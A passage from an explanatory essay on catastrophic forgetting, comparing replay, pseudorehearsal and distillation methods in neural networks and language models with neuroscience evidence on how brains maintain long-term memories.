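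The simplest method is experience replay, which adds old examples from a stored sample, called a buffer, to each batch of new ones. An update that helps the new task but harms the old one now increases the loss. *Pseudorehearsal in value function approximation* (Marochko, Johard and Mazzara, 2017) traces the name "experience replay" to Lin's work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.

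Rehearsing a small sample of old examples can greatly reduce forgetting. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, trained networks in sequence on five shuffled-digit tasks like those in the EWC experiments. After plain training, one network's average score over all five tasks was 0.28 out of 1. Keeping 5 per cent of the old examples raised this to 0.86, and keeping 50 per cent raised it only to 0.88.

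McAlister and colleagues also tried gradient episodic memory, which uses the stored examples only to check each update. If an update would increase the loss on an old task, the method changes the update's direction just enough to prevent this. With 5 per cent of the examples, it scored 0.78. They conclude that a developer who has old examples gets better results by training on them.

A buffer can still be too small, and replay can interfere with new learning. Antonov, Sviatov and Sukhov (2021), in *Continuous learning of spiking networks trained with local rules*, taught a network to recognise digits and then letters. Its neurons communicate in brief pulses, and it learns by a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). Before learning the letters, it recognised 93.6 per cent of digits. The table shows the percentages of digits and letters it recognised afterwards.

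| Training on the letters | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| No replay | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| 6 stored digit images per class | 74.5 | 74.0 |
| 240 stored digit images per class | 91.1 | 77.8 |
| All digits and letters together | 92.0 | 79.7 |

Replaying six stored images per class barely helped with the digits. With 240, the network kept nearly all its skill with digits but scored almost ten percentage points lower on letters than it did without replay. Training on all the data together gave a similar balance between digits and letters, so the network or its learning rule probably limited performance more than the buffer did.

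Dark experience replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, introduced, keeps more information about each example. With every stored input x, it records the network's logits z, the raw scores that the network gave each possible answer at that time. Later training minimises

total loss = new-task loss + α × average of ‖z − h(x)‖² over the buffer

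Here h(x) is the vector of the current network's logits for x, and α sets the weight given to the old responses. DER is a form of distillation, which means training a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model. Its teacher is the same network at earlier points in training.

Suppose a network once gave an image of a seven the scores 4 for "seven", 2 for "one" and −3 for "zero", and new training has since lowered the score for "one" to 0. If the buffer held only the correct label, the loss on this example would fall from 0.13 to 0.02, so the change would count as an improvement under ordinary replay. DER gives it a penalty of 4α, because the scores no longer reflect this seven's partial resemblance to a one.

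DER records logits throughout training, not only at the end of a task, so it can work when one task blends into the next. In Buzzega and colleagues' tests, it outperformed established methods while using limited resources. But the recorded logits may include mistakes because the network was still learning when it produced them. DER also needs the old inputs, which the company with the legal documents does not have.

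### Generating examples from random inputs

Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal in 1995. It replaces stored examples with random inputs and the old network's recorded outputs for them, so it needs only the old network. According to Marochko and colleagues, pure noise inputs almost completely eliminated interference in Robins's experiments. Robins's explanation was that even random inputs produce activity in the deeper layers similar to that produced by real data. Frean and Robins later offered another explanation, based on single-layer networks. They argued that the random examples approximate the average input, and that training on this average makes the updates for different patterns less likely to disturb one another. Using the average directly worked about as well as using random examples.

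Marochko and colleagues found pseudorehearsal hard to tune when they taught an agent to balance a pole on a cart. In single runs at one learning rate, training with 50 random examples and replacing them every 50 attempts gave a median of about 2,140 steps before the pole fell. With 30 examples replaced every 30 attempts, the median was 53 steps, worse than the 206 steps of an agent acting at random. Without pseudorehearsal, the median was 370 to 400 steps.

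Some of that variation is probably chance. Marochko and colleagues averaged ten runs for one version of the task in which the agent could observe everything. The agent lasted 1,561 steps on average without pseudorehearsal and 859 with the best pseudorehearsal setting. This is weak support for using the method in that version, though it did better in some runs where the agent could observe less.

An attractor network can turn random input into a more useful training example. The developer starts the network in a random state, lets it settle, and adds the resting state to the training data. Robins and McCallum applied this method to Hopfield networks in 1998. According to McAlister and colleagues, it reduced forgetting, particularly when the generated states resembled the patterns the network had learned. In *Catastrophic Forgetting and the Pseudorehearsal Solution in Hopfield Networks* (2007),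 McCallum developed the method further and compared it with a procedure called unlearning.

McAlister and colleagues extended it to dense associative memories, which compare the current state with a set of memory vectors and raise each similarity to a power n. With n = 2, the network behaves like a Hopfield network. As n increases, the closest match dominates. If one memory vector is twice as similar to the current state as another, it counts four times as much at n = 2 but about a million times as much at n = 20. The table gives the average scores over the same five digit tasks.

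| Training method | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Pseudorehearsal, with 5% as many generated as original examples | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Pseudorehearsal, with 50% as many | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Replay of 5% of the original examples | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Pseudorehearsal helped only a little at n = 2, even with ten times as many generated examples. McAlister and colleagues suggest that the memory vectors hold fragments of the data at low n and complete prototypes at high n. A random starting state would therefore be more likely to settle into something resembling an old example at high n. Real examples still worked better than generated ones, even at n = 20.

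### Why pseudorehearsal is explicit

Pseudorehearsal in an attractor network is explicit rehearsal because the old pattern passes through the network, even though the process starts from noise and uses no stored data. The noise only sets the starting state. The network then settles completely into a pattern, and training writes that pattern into the weights again.

The same classification applies to networks without resting states, because a random input paired with the old network's output is still an example of the old behaviour.

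An attractor network sometimes settles into a spurious state, a stable state it was not trained on, such as a blend of several memories. Retraining on the blend may help preserve those memories, even though the network has not reactivated any of them individually. This is still explicit rehearsal of the blend, and any benefit to the original memories depends on how similar they are to it.

In the earlier four-neuron network, for example, with pattern A at a strength of 0.25 and B at 1, every possible starting state leads to B or its mirror image. So pseudorehearsal would strengthen B and do nothing to restore A, however many random starts it used. Noise-driven correlations would still contain a trace of A, but in Wei and Koulakov's model a trace that weak could not return a memory to full strength.

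### Why noise fails in image networks

An attractor network settles from random input into something like its old data, but an image classifier only labels the input, which remains noise. Antonov and colleagues cite work by Atkinson and others showing that pseudorehearsal with white noise fails in deep convolutional networks, which recognise images through many layers of small filters. Random noise has a very different structure from real images, so keeping the network's old answers to noise may do little to protect its answers to photographs or handwriting.

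Antonov and colleagues tried to solve this with more realistic inputs. They drew images of one to three bars at random angles, which resemble pen strokes, and had the old network label them as digits. They then mixed 2,400 of these images per class into the training on letters. Compared with no rehearsal, this lowered accuracy on digits from 73.3 to 43.5 per cent and on letters from 87.3 to 79.0 per cent.

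A likely reason is that the labels were nearly arbitrary. The network had to assign even a single diagonal bar to a digit class, and training then reinforced that choice thousands of times. Because this network learned by local rules, the result may not carry over to networks that learn by gradient descent.

Generative replay replaces stored examples with realistic, model-generated examples of the old tasks. The developer trains the generator while the old data are still available, then mixes its output into later training. For image classifiers, the generator is a second model that the developer must build and maintain, and the quality of its examples limits how well rehearsal works.

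### Language models as their own generators

A language model is already a generator, since it produces text by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) at random according to learned probabilities. The resulting text resembles its training data, much as an attractor network started from a random state settles into a stored pattern.

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes two ways to generate examples for rehearsal. In self-synthesised rehearsal, earlier saved versions of the model create and refine examples to mix with the new data. In the paper's own method, the base model reconstructs a general set of instructions and answers, intended to resemble the data that first taught it to follow instructions.

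Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use a simpler procedure with no stored prompts. Before the new training, they make a reference copy, a frozen copy of the model, and let it generate text freely. During training, they penalise the current model for giving different next-token probabilities from the reference copy on this text:

total loss = new-task loss + λ × average of Σ p_ref log(p_ref / p_new)

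The sum is over every possible next token, where p_ref is the token's probability in the reference copy and p_new is its probability in the current model. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference copy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the current model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08.

Ordinary training on the generated text has the same average gradient as the KL penalty, because on average their losses differ only by a constant. But each generated token is only one sampled choice, whereas the KL penalty compares the full set of probabilities. The KL penalty is therefore less noisy, and it worked better in Marek and colleagues' tests.

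In one test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in sequence: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting them, and adding modulo 1,000. Plain training wiped out its accuracy on earlier tasks, but replaying examples the model had generated prevented the loss entirely. In another test, a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text then learned mathematics. Replaying text it had generated protected its earlier learning as well as replaying the original text did.

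The experiment closest to commercial practice used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small conversational model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Marek and colleagues trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge.

The penalty worked equally well when the probe inputs, on which training compares the current model with the reference copy, came from another model's training data. The old model's responses to reasonably similar text may therefore matter more than the original data. Ordinary next-token training on the substitute text, without those responses, caused more forgetting than using no replay at all. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model was then learning yet another new distribution.

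The company with the legal documents could use this method, since it has the model's weights and can make a reference copy before training. But Marek and colleagues had the model generate text from only a start-of-document marker. Their first three samples began as a report of a clinical trial, a discussion of Cinderella and a piece of computer code. None was a conversation, let alone a refusal. The tests measured knowledge, so they don't show how well such samples preserve refusals.

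Spare capacity matters too. Marek and colleagues trained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, about 17,000 tokens per parameter. When they trained it further on Spanish, any improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with the KL penalty. A model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without losing English. Forgetting in language models can therefore depend on spare capacity as well as the order in which data arrive. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, so they don't show how close today's large models are to running out of capacity.

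Developers can also combine generated and original examples. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose original post-training data are public. The training mixture combined part of that data with conversations and reasoning that the unmodified model had generated. A company adapting a closed model's weights would have only the generated examples.

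### How the cost grows with the number of memories

Only one assembly can be active at once, so each additional memory adds to the time reactivation takes. In Fauth and van Rossum's model, about 23 seconds of activity closes 90 per cent of the gap between a synapse's weight and its maximum. If each assembly needed that much activity every night, eight hours would be enough for about 1,250 assemblies, though separate networks could work in parallel.

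The lifelong-learning model also needs more rehearsals as it stores more memories. Its forgetting curve has a characteristic time of 18τ, which implies that the network can recall about 2,900 memories at once. It rehearses each of them five times per τ, or roughly 90 rehearsals for every new memory it learns.

With stored examples, the amount of training grows as well as the storage. Suppose every task requires one unit of training and the developer replays a share r of the data from each earlier task. The total for T tasks is

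T + rT(T − 1)/2

When r is 5 per cent, 100 tasks require about 350 units, of which about 250 are replay. A fixed-size buffer avoids this growth but leaves fewer examples for each task. If it holds 1,000 examples, each of 100 tasks gets only ten.

Rehearsing with a language model's own samples does not require a growing archive, only the reference copy and the computation to generate and compare text. Marek and colleagues usually made each replay batch a quarter the size of the new-data batch, and replay let them train faster without much forgetting. But a fixed number of samples has to cover everything the model can do. If a behaviour appears in one sample in 10,000, a set of 10,000 random samples has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A developer can generate more text or prompt for the behaviour, but prompting only works if they know in advance which behaviour to protect.

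Implicit rehearsal would, in theory, need no such list, since the noise does not have to be aimed at any particular memory.

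## What brains and brain models show

Brains reactivate recent memories during sleep and rest, and interrupting this can harm the memories, which is fairly good evidence for explicit rehearsal. The evidence is much weaker for memories months or years old, which are the ones Wei and Koulakov wanted to explain. Some experiments suggest that old memories need synapses that can still change, but they do not show whether whole patterns or faint correlations drive the changes. Nobody seems to have tested implicit rehearsal directly.

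### Correlations at strong synapses

Wei and Koulakov proposed a test. If correlated activity keeps synapses from decaying, neurons whose ongoing activity is more strongly correlated should have stronger synapses between them.

A synapse also adds to the correlation between the two neurons it connects, because the sending neuron makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire. Stronger synapses add more correlation, so a simple measurement would show the predicted relationship even if nothing were renewing the synapses. The prediction therefore concerns only the correlation that the rest of the network produces.

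In the model, nearly all of the correlation comes from the rest of the network. If every stored pattern has the same strength c, the noise-driven correlation between two different neurons at any moment works out as

correlation = (σ²/2τ) × g/(1 − gc) × wᵢⱼ

This is proportional to the weight. Suppose a network has stored five patterns. Two neurons that agree in all five have a weight of 5c/N, and two that agree in only four have a weight of 3c/N, so the first pair's correlation is five thirds as large. The direct connections between two neurons account for a share of 1 − gc of their correlation, which is about 3 per cent at the upper stable point of 9.67, and the rest comes through other neurons. Removing the pair's own contribution should therefore hardly weaken the relationship.

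But finding this relationship in a brain would not prove that noise maintains memories. The equation describes how weights shape activity, so it would hold even in a network that had stopped learning. Implicit rehearsal also requires activity to shape the weights. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the correlation between two neurons and see whether the strength of the synapse between them changed accordingly.

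Explicit rehearsal should have similar effects, because reactivating a pattern makes its neurons fire together. *A Model of Late Long-Term Potentiation Simulates Aspects of Memory Maintenance* assumes that ongoing activity repeatedly reactivates strong synapses. It predicts that average calcium levels at a synapse rise after long-term potentiation (LTP), the lasting strengthening of a synapse. High activity at strong synapses would fit either implicit or explicit rehearsal.

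Wei and Koulakov suggest measuring a synapse's strength and the ongoing activity of its two neurons at the same time. To remove the synapse's own effect, they mention using drugs or, for synapses that run in only one direction, looking only at correlations in which the receiving neuron fires first. Such a synapse can make the receiving neuron fire after the sending neuron but not before it, so these correlations must come from the rest of the network or from shared input.

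They also suggest inferring the learning rule from the same data by finding the time window that best relates the measured correlations to the measured synaptic strengths. This could test their mechanism more strictly than the correlation alone. The mechanism needs a rule that weakens synapses when correlations last too long, so a best-fitting window with no weakening would be evidence against it.

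Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) provide the closest existing data in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. They recorded neurons in one mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. They trained a computer model on the recordings and used it to predict each neuron's response to 250 new ten-second clips. Across 6,608 connected pairs, larger synapses joined neurons with more similar predicted responses (p = 4 × 10⁻²¹). This held after they adjusted for the length over which the two neurons' branches ran close together.

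We would expect this relationship from implicit rehearsal, but also from almost any theory in which neurons that fire together strengthen their connections. The measure compares responses to videos, so it leaves out the spontaneous fluctuations that matter for Wei and Koulakov's prediction. It also does not isolate the effect of the synapse itself. Ding and colleagues also found that artificial recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task developed a similar preference for connecting neurons with similar responses. The pattern can evidently arise from learning a task, without needing noise to maintain it afterwards.

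Another check is to compare synapses that join the same two neurons. Both are exposed to the same correlation between the two neurons' activity, so if that correlation sets their strength, they should be about equally strong. *A Dynamic Connectome Supports the Emergence of Stable Computational Function* cites measurements in which the sizes of such synapses on the same dendrite (a branch of the receiving neuron) had correlation coefficients of only 0.23 to 0.34. By a conservative estimate, more than half of synaptic strength seemed to come from random processes that do not depend on activity.

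That does not refute implicit rehearsal, because memories in the model can survive random changes in individual synapses. But it does suggest that strength and correlation will be only loosely related. A fair test would need many synapses and probably have to add up all the synapses joining each pair of neurons.

Wei and Koulakov also predict that synaptic changes should last longer in a living animal than in a slice of brain tissue, because ongoing activity renews them. In published measurements, the changes last hours in slices and weeks in animals. But those measurements came before the model, and slices differ from living brains in many other ways. Explicit rehearsal would also make synaptic changes last longer in an active brain.

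### Removing the receptors that learning depends on

A more direct approach is to stop synapses from changing and see whether old memories survive. Many synapses need NMDA receptors to change. These receptors let calcium into the receiving neuron when it and the sending neuron are active close together in time, and the calcium starts the chemical reactions that strengthen or weaken the synapse.

Cui and colleagues (2004) trained genetically modified mice and, several months later, switched off production of an essential part of the NMDA receptor in the forebrain. Smolen, Baxter and Byrne (2020) report in *Comparing Theories for the Maintenance of Late LTP and Long-Term Memory* that the mice had trouble retaining old fear memories, both of the place where they had been shocked and of the signal that preceded the shock. Losing the receptor also impaired old taste memories.

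The mice had learned with their receptors intact, so poor learning cannot explain the result. Poor recall could explain it if retrieving a memory also required the receptors, but *NMDA Receptors Are Not Required for Pattern Completion During Associative Memory Recall* argues against this. An earlier study had found impaired recall in mice without the receptors in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The paper attributes that impairment more to weak learning and consolidation than to retrieval. A storage problem is therefore the more likely explanation of the 2004 result, though this evidence does not establish that for every kind of memory or every part of the forebrain.

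If the problem was in storage, the experiment is good evidence that old memories need some form of continuing renewal, but it cannot show whether that form is explicit or implicit rehearsal. The receptors respond when a whole pattern becomes active in explicit rehearsal, and would respond to small correlated fluctuations in implicit rehearsal, so removing them stops both. Even the speed of the loss might not distinguish the two, because both Wei and Koulakov's model and Fauth and van Rossum's would lose memories within days if renewal stopped.

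The result is more informative about a third possibility, in which a synapse maintains itself chemically without activity. Smolen and colleagues compared this with reactivation in a simulation of a single synapse. Without feedback, stimulation more than doubled the synapse's strength, but it returned almost to its starting level in about ten hours. They then tested three feedback loops separately. In two of them, an enzyme kept itself active (CaMKII in one, PKMζ in the other). In the third, the synapse was repeatedly reactivated, and reactivation had a larger effect when the synapse was stronger.

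Each loop could maintain the potentiation, but the PKMζ loop did so only if the model assumed that the enzyme also maintained a chemical tag that let the synapse take up new proteins. Without this assumption, the enzyme stayed active by itself but the synapse still weakened.

If either enzyme loop were enough on its own, removing NMDA receptors months later should do little harm. The 2004 result therefore favours a role for activity, but Smolen and colleagues show that reactivation and self-sustaining enzymes could work together. Direct evidence on the enzymes is mixed. PKMζ activity stays raised for at least a month after spatial learning, and inhibiting the enzyme disrupts several kinds of long-term memory. However, two groups found normal memory in mice without the PKMζ gene, while another found impaired memory after reducing the enzyme.

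The reactivation loop is not specific to explicit rehearsal, either. It gives a strong synapse brief pulses of calcium, which could come from an entire pattern reactivating or, at least in principle, from random fluctuations. We cannot distinguish these cases with a model of one synapse, because they differ in the activity of the whole network, which the model does not specify.

### When blocking the receptors helps

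Villarreal and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result in 2002. In their experiments, drugs that blocked NMDA receptors prolonged both potentiation and memory.

The two results may be compatible, because the receptors take part in weakening synapses as well as strengthening them. Blocking the receptors prevents renewal, but it can also prevent new activity from erasing an existing memory. Whether the memory benefits depends on which effect is larger during the block. Protection from erasure might matter more for a recent memory, and renewal might matter more for an old one. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments used different methods, so the age of the memory may not be why their results differ.

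The result is a problem for Wei and Koulakov's description of decay. In their model, synapses weaken at a fixed rate whatever the network is doing, so a drug that stopped learning could only speed up the loss of a memory the network does not revisit. If the drug slows the loss instead, at least part of the forgetting must depend on the receptors, and that part is closer to interference than to decay.

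*Rewiring of adult neural networks* (Fauth, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that blocking calcium entry through NMDA channels stabilises dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry most excitatory synapses, and increases their number. Applying NMDA removes spines. Many neurons seem to grow connections after a long drop in activity and lose them after a long rise. This response, called homeostatic plasticity, helps keep their activity within a normal range. In some experiments, however, prolonged inhibition led neurons to lose spines.

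Removing the receptors for a long time may therefore alter the network as well as stop rehearsal. Researchers would need to measure activity and connectivity during that time to know which of these caused an old memory to fail.

### Interrupting replay during sleep

After an animal learns something, groups of neurons that were active during the experience become active together again, especially during sleep. Neuroscientists call this replay. Any strengthening that results is explicit rehearsal, because the earlier pattern returns.

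Smolen and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment in which Gridchyn and colleagues disrupted the reactivation of hippocampal neurons associated with a particular environment while animals slept. This impaired the animals' memory of where a goal was in that environment. Because the intervention targeted particular neurons, a general effect of poor sleep is a less likely explanation than if the researchers had kept the animals awake.

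Silencing neurons to interrupt reactivation gives better evidence for explicit rehearsal than the receptor experiments do, because it leaves the mechanisms of plasticity in place. It also removes the neurons' small correlated fluctuations, so it doesn't perfectly separate explicit from implicit rehearsal. But brief interruptions that occur only when the pattern reappears should leave most of the background fluctuations intact.

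The experiment concerns the period soon after learning. Fauth and colleagues describe replay, for example during slow-wave sleep, as essential for consolidation, but this does not establish what maintains the memory years later. In Wei and Koulakov's account, consolidation must make a memory strong enough for noise to maintain it, and replay could do this. They would therefore also expect a new memory to weaken when replay fails. To challenge implicit rehearsal, an experiment would have to show that memories still need replay after consolidation.

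### Memories that survive in noisy activity

A memory's survival in a noisy network does not always count as implicit rehearsal. Hiratani and Fukai (2014), in *Interplay between Short- and Long-Term Plasticity in Cell-Assembly Formation*, simulated 2,500 excitatory and 500 inhibitory neurons with random connections. They stimulated a fifth of the excitatory neurons for 30 seconds, which strengthened the connections among them enough to form a cell assembly. They then let the network run with only its own irregular activity.

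Whether the assembly lasted depended on the strength of short-term depression. In the model, this strength depends on the release probability, which is the share of a synapse's transmitter supply that each spike uses up. At a probability of 0.1, the assembly was still clearly visible after 30 minutes. At 0.5, it had almost disappeared after several minutes, even when the initial stimulation lasted three minutes.

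With two assemblies, the best value was different:

| Release probability | What happened to the two assemblies |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | One remained active and the other disappeared |
| 0.2 | Both survived and took turns being active, usually for 30 to 60 minutes |
| 0.35 | Both weakened rapidly |

If short-term depression is too weak, one assembly dominates, and if it is too strong, neither can sustain itself. When memories last, the assemblies fire more than the surrounding neurons. This is explicit rehearsal, because the network keeps revisiting the patterns. The memories withstand the background noise in this network, whereas noise renews them in Wei and Koulakov's model.

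The two models also use different learning rules. Hiratani and Fukai found that a symmetric rule, which responds to the time between two spikes but not to their order, was crucial for retaining several assemblies and combining them into stable groups. Wei and Koulakov's simulations used a rule that depends on order, though their equation would also allow a symmetric rule that weakens synapses when the gap between spikes is longer. So knowing whether a real synapse follows a symmetric rule would not be enough to choose between the models.

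Ikeda, Akita and Takahashi (2025), in *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity*, come closer to showing a benefit from noise. They simulated 80 excitatory and 20 inhibitory neurons whose random firing produced continuous spontaneous activity. They presented four stimuli 900 times each over an hour, then left the network without stimuli for 12 hours. Before and after, they measured how long after a stimulus they could still tell from the network's activity which of the four it had been.

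This trace lasted longer after the 12 hours. The improvement was greatest when the network was near a critical state, where activity neither died out nor grew out of control. In such a network, stimulation had raised 6 per cent of the excitatory-to-excitatory weights from near zero to near one, and 85 per cent of these were still at 0.5 or above 12 hours later. At high noise levels, excitatory synapses were more likely to strengthen at first but less likely to stay strong, so more noise was not always better.

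Ikeda and colleagues then repeated the procedure with living neurons in a dish. The trace again lasted longer 24 hours after stimulation than before it (p = 0.038). The number of stimuli that one could distinguish using the activity also increased gradually over those 24 hours, which suggests that the stimulation was not the only cause.

The result is consistent with implicit rehearsal but does not rule out other explanations. Spontaneous activity in these networks includes bursts involving many neurons, and a burst may reactivate the group that a stimulus had strengthened. The trace is a brief response to a new stimulus, so its duration does not measure how long a memory is stored. The experiment supports the broader idea that a network can keep strengthening what it has learned without outside repetition.

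### Memories that do not need rehearsal

Some memories might survive because the processes that change synapses happen not to affect them. Susman and colleagues studied memories that are cycles of activity instead of resting states. Whereas a Hopfield pattern uses connections that are equal in both directions, a cycle uses opposite ones, so that one neuron excites a second while the second inhibits the first.

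This difference matters because a network must keep its activity from growing out of control. Connections that are equal in both directions can create strong positive feedback, and homeostatic plasticity gradually erases the memory as it limits that feedback. Connections that are opposite in the two directions mainly set the speed of a cycle. They are less likely to destabilise the network, so homeostatic plasticity can leave them in place.

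Susman and colleagues stored both kinds of memory in simulated networks of 128 neurons while the individual weights fluctuated at random. They tried several ways of keeping the network stable, including adjusting the weights to keep each neuron near a target firing rate and weakening connections between neurons whose activity was correlated. With both of these methods, the resting-state memories faded quickly while the cycles persisted. The second method also shows that correlated activity can erase a memory as well as renew it, depending on the learning rule.

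However, cycles do not solve the problem that Wei and Koulakov began with. When every weight simply decayed at a constant rate, both kinds of memory disappeared equally fast. Susman and colleagues also make predictions that distinguish their idea from others. Recalling a long-term memory should produce oscillations, which should be faster for stronger memories, and learning should change the two directions of a connection in opposite ways more than in the same way.

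Gallinaro, Gašparović and Rotter (2022), in *Homeostatic control of synaptic rewiring in recurrent networks*, describe a memory that is almost silent. In their model, neurons grow or remove connections to keep their firing rates near a target. Stimulating a group of neurons makes them fire too much, so they remove connections. When the stimulation stops, they fire too little and grow new ones. Because they all do this at the same time, many connect to each other.

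After eight rounds of stimulation, the connectivity within one such group rose from about 0.10 to 0.21. The network's ordinary activity looked the same as before, but stimulating half of the group made the other half respond too, which showed that the memory was there. These memories form quickly and fade slowly because stimulation changes connections in a definite direction, while forgetting happens through random rewiring.

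A closer look at the ordinary activity showed that neurons in the group were slightly more likely to fire together than other neurons were. Implicit rehearsal would use a similar trace, but this one does not keep the memory from fading. An experimenter who found such a trace in a brain would still have to show that it renews the memory. In Gallinaro and colleagues' model, recalling the memory does strengthen it, but that is explicit rehearsal.

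### Stability while synapses come and go

It is still unclear what stays stable. Fauth and colleagues describe three possibilities. A core of long-lived synapses may hold a memory, although this cannot explain every case. Two neurons may stay connected while the individual synapses between them come and go. Finally, which neurons are connected may change, as long as the group as a whole remains strongly connected. Hebbian changes can support the last two possibilities by stabilising new synapses that fit the existing connections.

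Representational drift is a gradual change in internal activity while the behaviour it supports stays the same. Implicit rehearsal may not prevent this drift, because noise renews whatever pattern the weights currently store. Fauth and colleagues note that drift might arise from Hebbian learning combined with random synaptic changes, according to existing models, but that no model yet explicitly combines drift with the creation and removal of synapses.

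It is hard to tell whether correlated activity helps large synapses last, partly because researchers can map a whole circuit at one moment or follow a small part of it for weeks, but cannot yet do both. Ding and colleagues' map shows a circuit at one moment, and answering the question would require following the synapses over time.

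## What could play the part of correlated noise in a network trained by gradient descent

A brain is always active, and its synapses can change in response to that activity. An ordinary language model is inactive between uses, and its weights change only during training. Anything that plays the part of correlated noise must therefore occur during training.

The best candidate is distillation from a reference copy of the old network, using probe inputs unrelated to the old behaviour. The reference copy's responses to these inputs depend on many of the same weights as the old behaviour, so training the current model to give the same responses can pull those weights back towards their old values. This resembles implicit rehearsal because the old behaviour need not appear during training. However, it requires a stored copy of the old network, which Wei and Koulakov's mechanism does not.

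### Matching the parts of the two systems

Nobody seems to have published a part-by-part comparison of Wei and Koulakov's mechanism with distillation. The table gives one as an analogy and shows where the analogy fails.

| Attractor network | Network trained by gradient descent | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in each neuron | Probe inputs | A developer chooses the inputs and supplies them only during training |
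| Feedback that shapes noise into traces of stored patterns | The model's mapping from inputs to outputs | Strong memories are not amplified in the same way |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) | The gradient of a distillation loss | The gradient measures an error against a teacher |
| Decay of synapses | Weight decay, or drift during new training | New training pushes weights in particular directions |
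| The upper stable strength | The reference copy | The copy lies outside the network |

The first row is the closest match. The network's weights supply the information about the old behaviour, so neither the noise nor the probe inputs need to contain any.

The match in the second row is looser. In Wei and Koulakov's network, feedback greatly amplifies fluctuations that resemble a strongly stored pattern. An image classifier has no such feedback, because an input passes through its layers only once. A language model does feed its output back in as it writes, but if that leads it to produce the old behaviour, the rehearsal is explicit.

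Weight decay, in the fourth row, is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It resembles the decay of synapses more closely than interference does, but it also happens only during training.

The analogy fails most seriously in the third row. STDP changes weights in response to correlations whether or not the weights need correcting, and decay has to balance the changes. A distillation gradient disappears once the model's outputs match its teacher's, so its effect depends on which model is the teacher.

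### Why a model's current outputs are not enough

Suppose a developer has no reference copy and trains the model to match its own present outputs on the probe inputs. With squared error, the loss is

loss = ½ × average of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_now)‖²

Here f(x; θ) is the model's output on probe input x with weights θ, and θ_now is the current value of the weights, held fixed as the target. The gradient is the average of Jᵀ(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ_now)), where the Jacobian J lists how much each output changes with each weight.

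Training starts at θ = θ_now, where the difference in the brackets is zero for every input, so the gradient is also zero, whatever the probe inputs are and however much the model has already forgotten. The same is true if the KL divergence is used instead, because it is also at its minimum there.

Suppose weight decay shrinks the weights a little. If the developer updates the target to match the shrunken weights, the gradient is zero again and nothing opposes further decay. If the developer keeps the old target, that target is now a reference copy.

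Training on answers sampled from the model does not solve the problem either. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, a sampled "yes" pushes the score for "yes" up by an amount proportional to 0.3, and a sampled "no" pushes it down by an amount proportional to 0.7. The average push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the same property for a student trained on a teacher's sampled words, where sampling adds an error that averages to zero. When the model is its own teacher, its updates consist only of this error. The error changes the weights randomly without returning them to any earlier value, and repeated rounds can compound the damage.

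A learning rule with stable points could avoid the need for a reference copy. One such rule is to train the model on whichever answer it currently finds most likely. If the model can only refuse or comply, a refusal probability of 0.6 would then rise towards 1, while a probability of 0.4 would fall towards 0. Like Wei and Koulakov's network, this system has two stable points with an unstable one between them. The rule works directly only on inputs where the model has to choose whether to refuse, so it is explicit rehearsal. It would also reinforce a wrong answer as strongly as a right one. Ordinary fine-tuning on new data is not known to have stable points that protect older behaviour.

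### Which changes the probe inputs can reverse

A network with a single linear layer shows what a reference copy can restore. The current network turns an input x into Wx, and the reference copy turns it into W\*x. The probe inputs average to zero and have covariance matrix S, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared-error loss then has the gradient (W − W\*)S. With step size η, the error after k steps is

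(W − W\*) after k steps = (W − W\*) at the start × (I − ηS)ᵏ

where I is the identity matrix. Along each principal direction of the probe inputs (an eigenvector of S), every step multiplies the error by 1 − η × variance. The table shows the result for a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps.

| Variance of the probe inputs in this direction | Error multiplied at each step by | Share of error left after 100 steps |
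|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second direction would need about 10,500 steps to recover as fully as the first does in 100. Larger steps would speed this up, but a step size above 2 would make the error in the first direction grow.

The probe inputs do not vary in the third direction, so matching the reference copy on them has no effect there. Suppose one input value measures how much legal vocabulary a text contains, another measures how dangerous a request is, and the second is zero in every probe input. New training could then change the network's response to dangerous requests in any way without increasing the distillation loss, so perfect agreement on the probe inputs would not show whether the old behaviour had survived.

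The best argument for using noise is that independent noise varies equally in every direction, so in a linear network it protects every direction equally.

Probe inputs can also hold a weight steady against continuing decay. If decay pulls a weight towards zero at a rate δ and distillation pulls it towards its old value at a rate equal to the variance, the weight settles at

old value × variance / (variance + δ)

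With δ at 0.01, the weight keeps 99 per cent of its old value when the variance is 1, half when the variance is 0.01, and none when the variance is zero. Unlike Wei and Koulakov's network, this one has no threshold below which recovery becomes impossible. The reference copy can restore even a weight that has fallen to zero, provided the probe inputs vary in that weight's direction.

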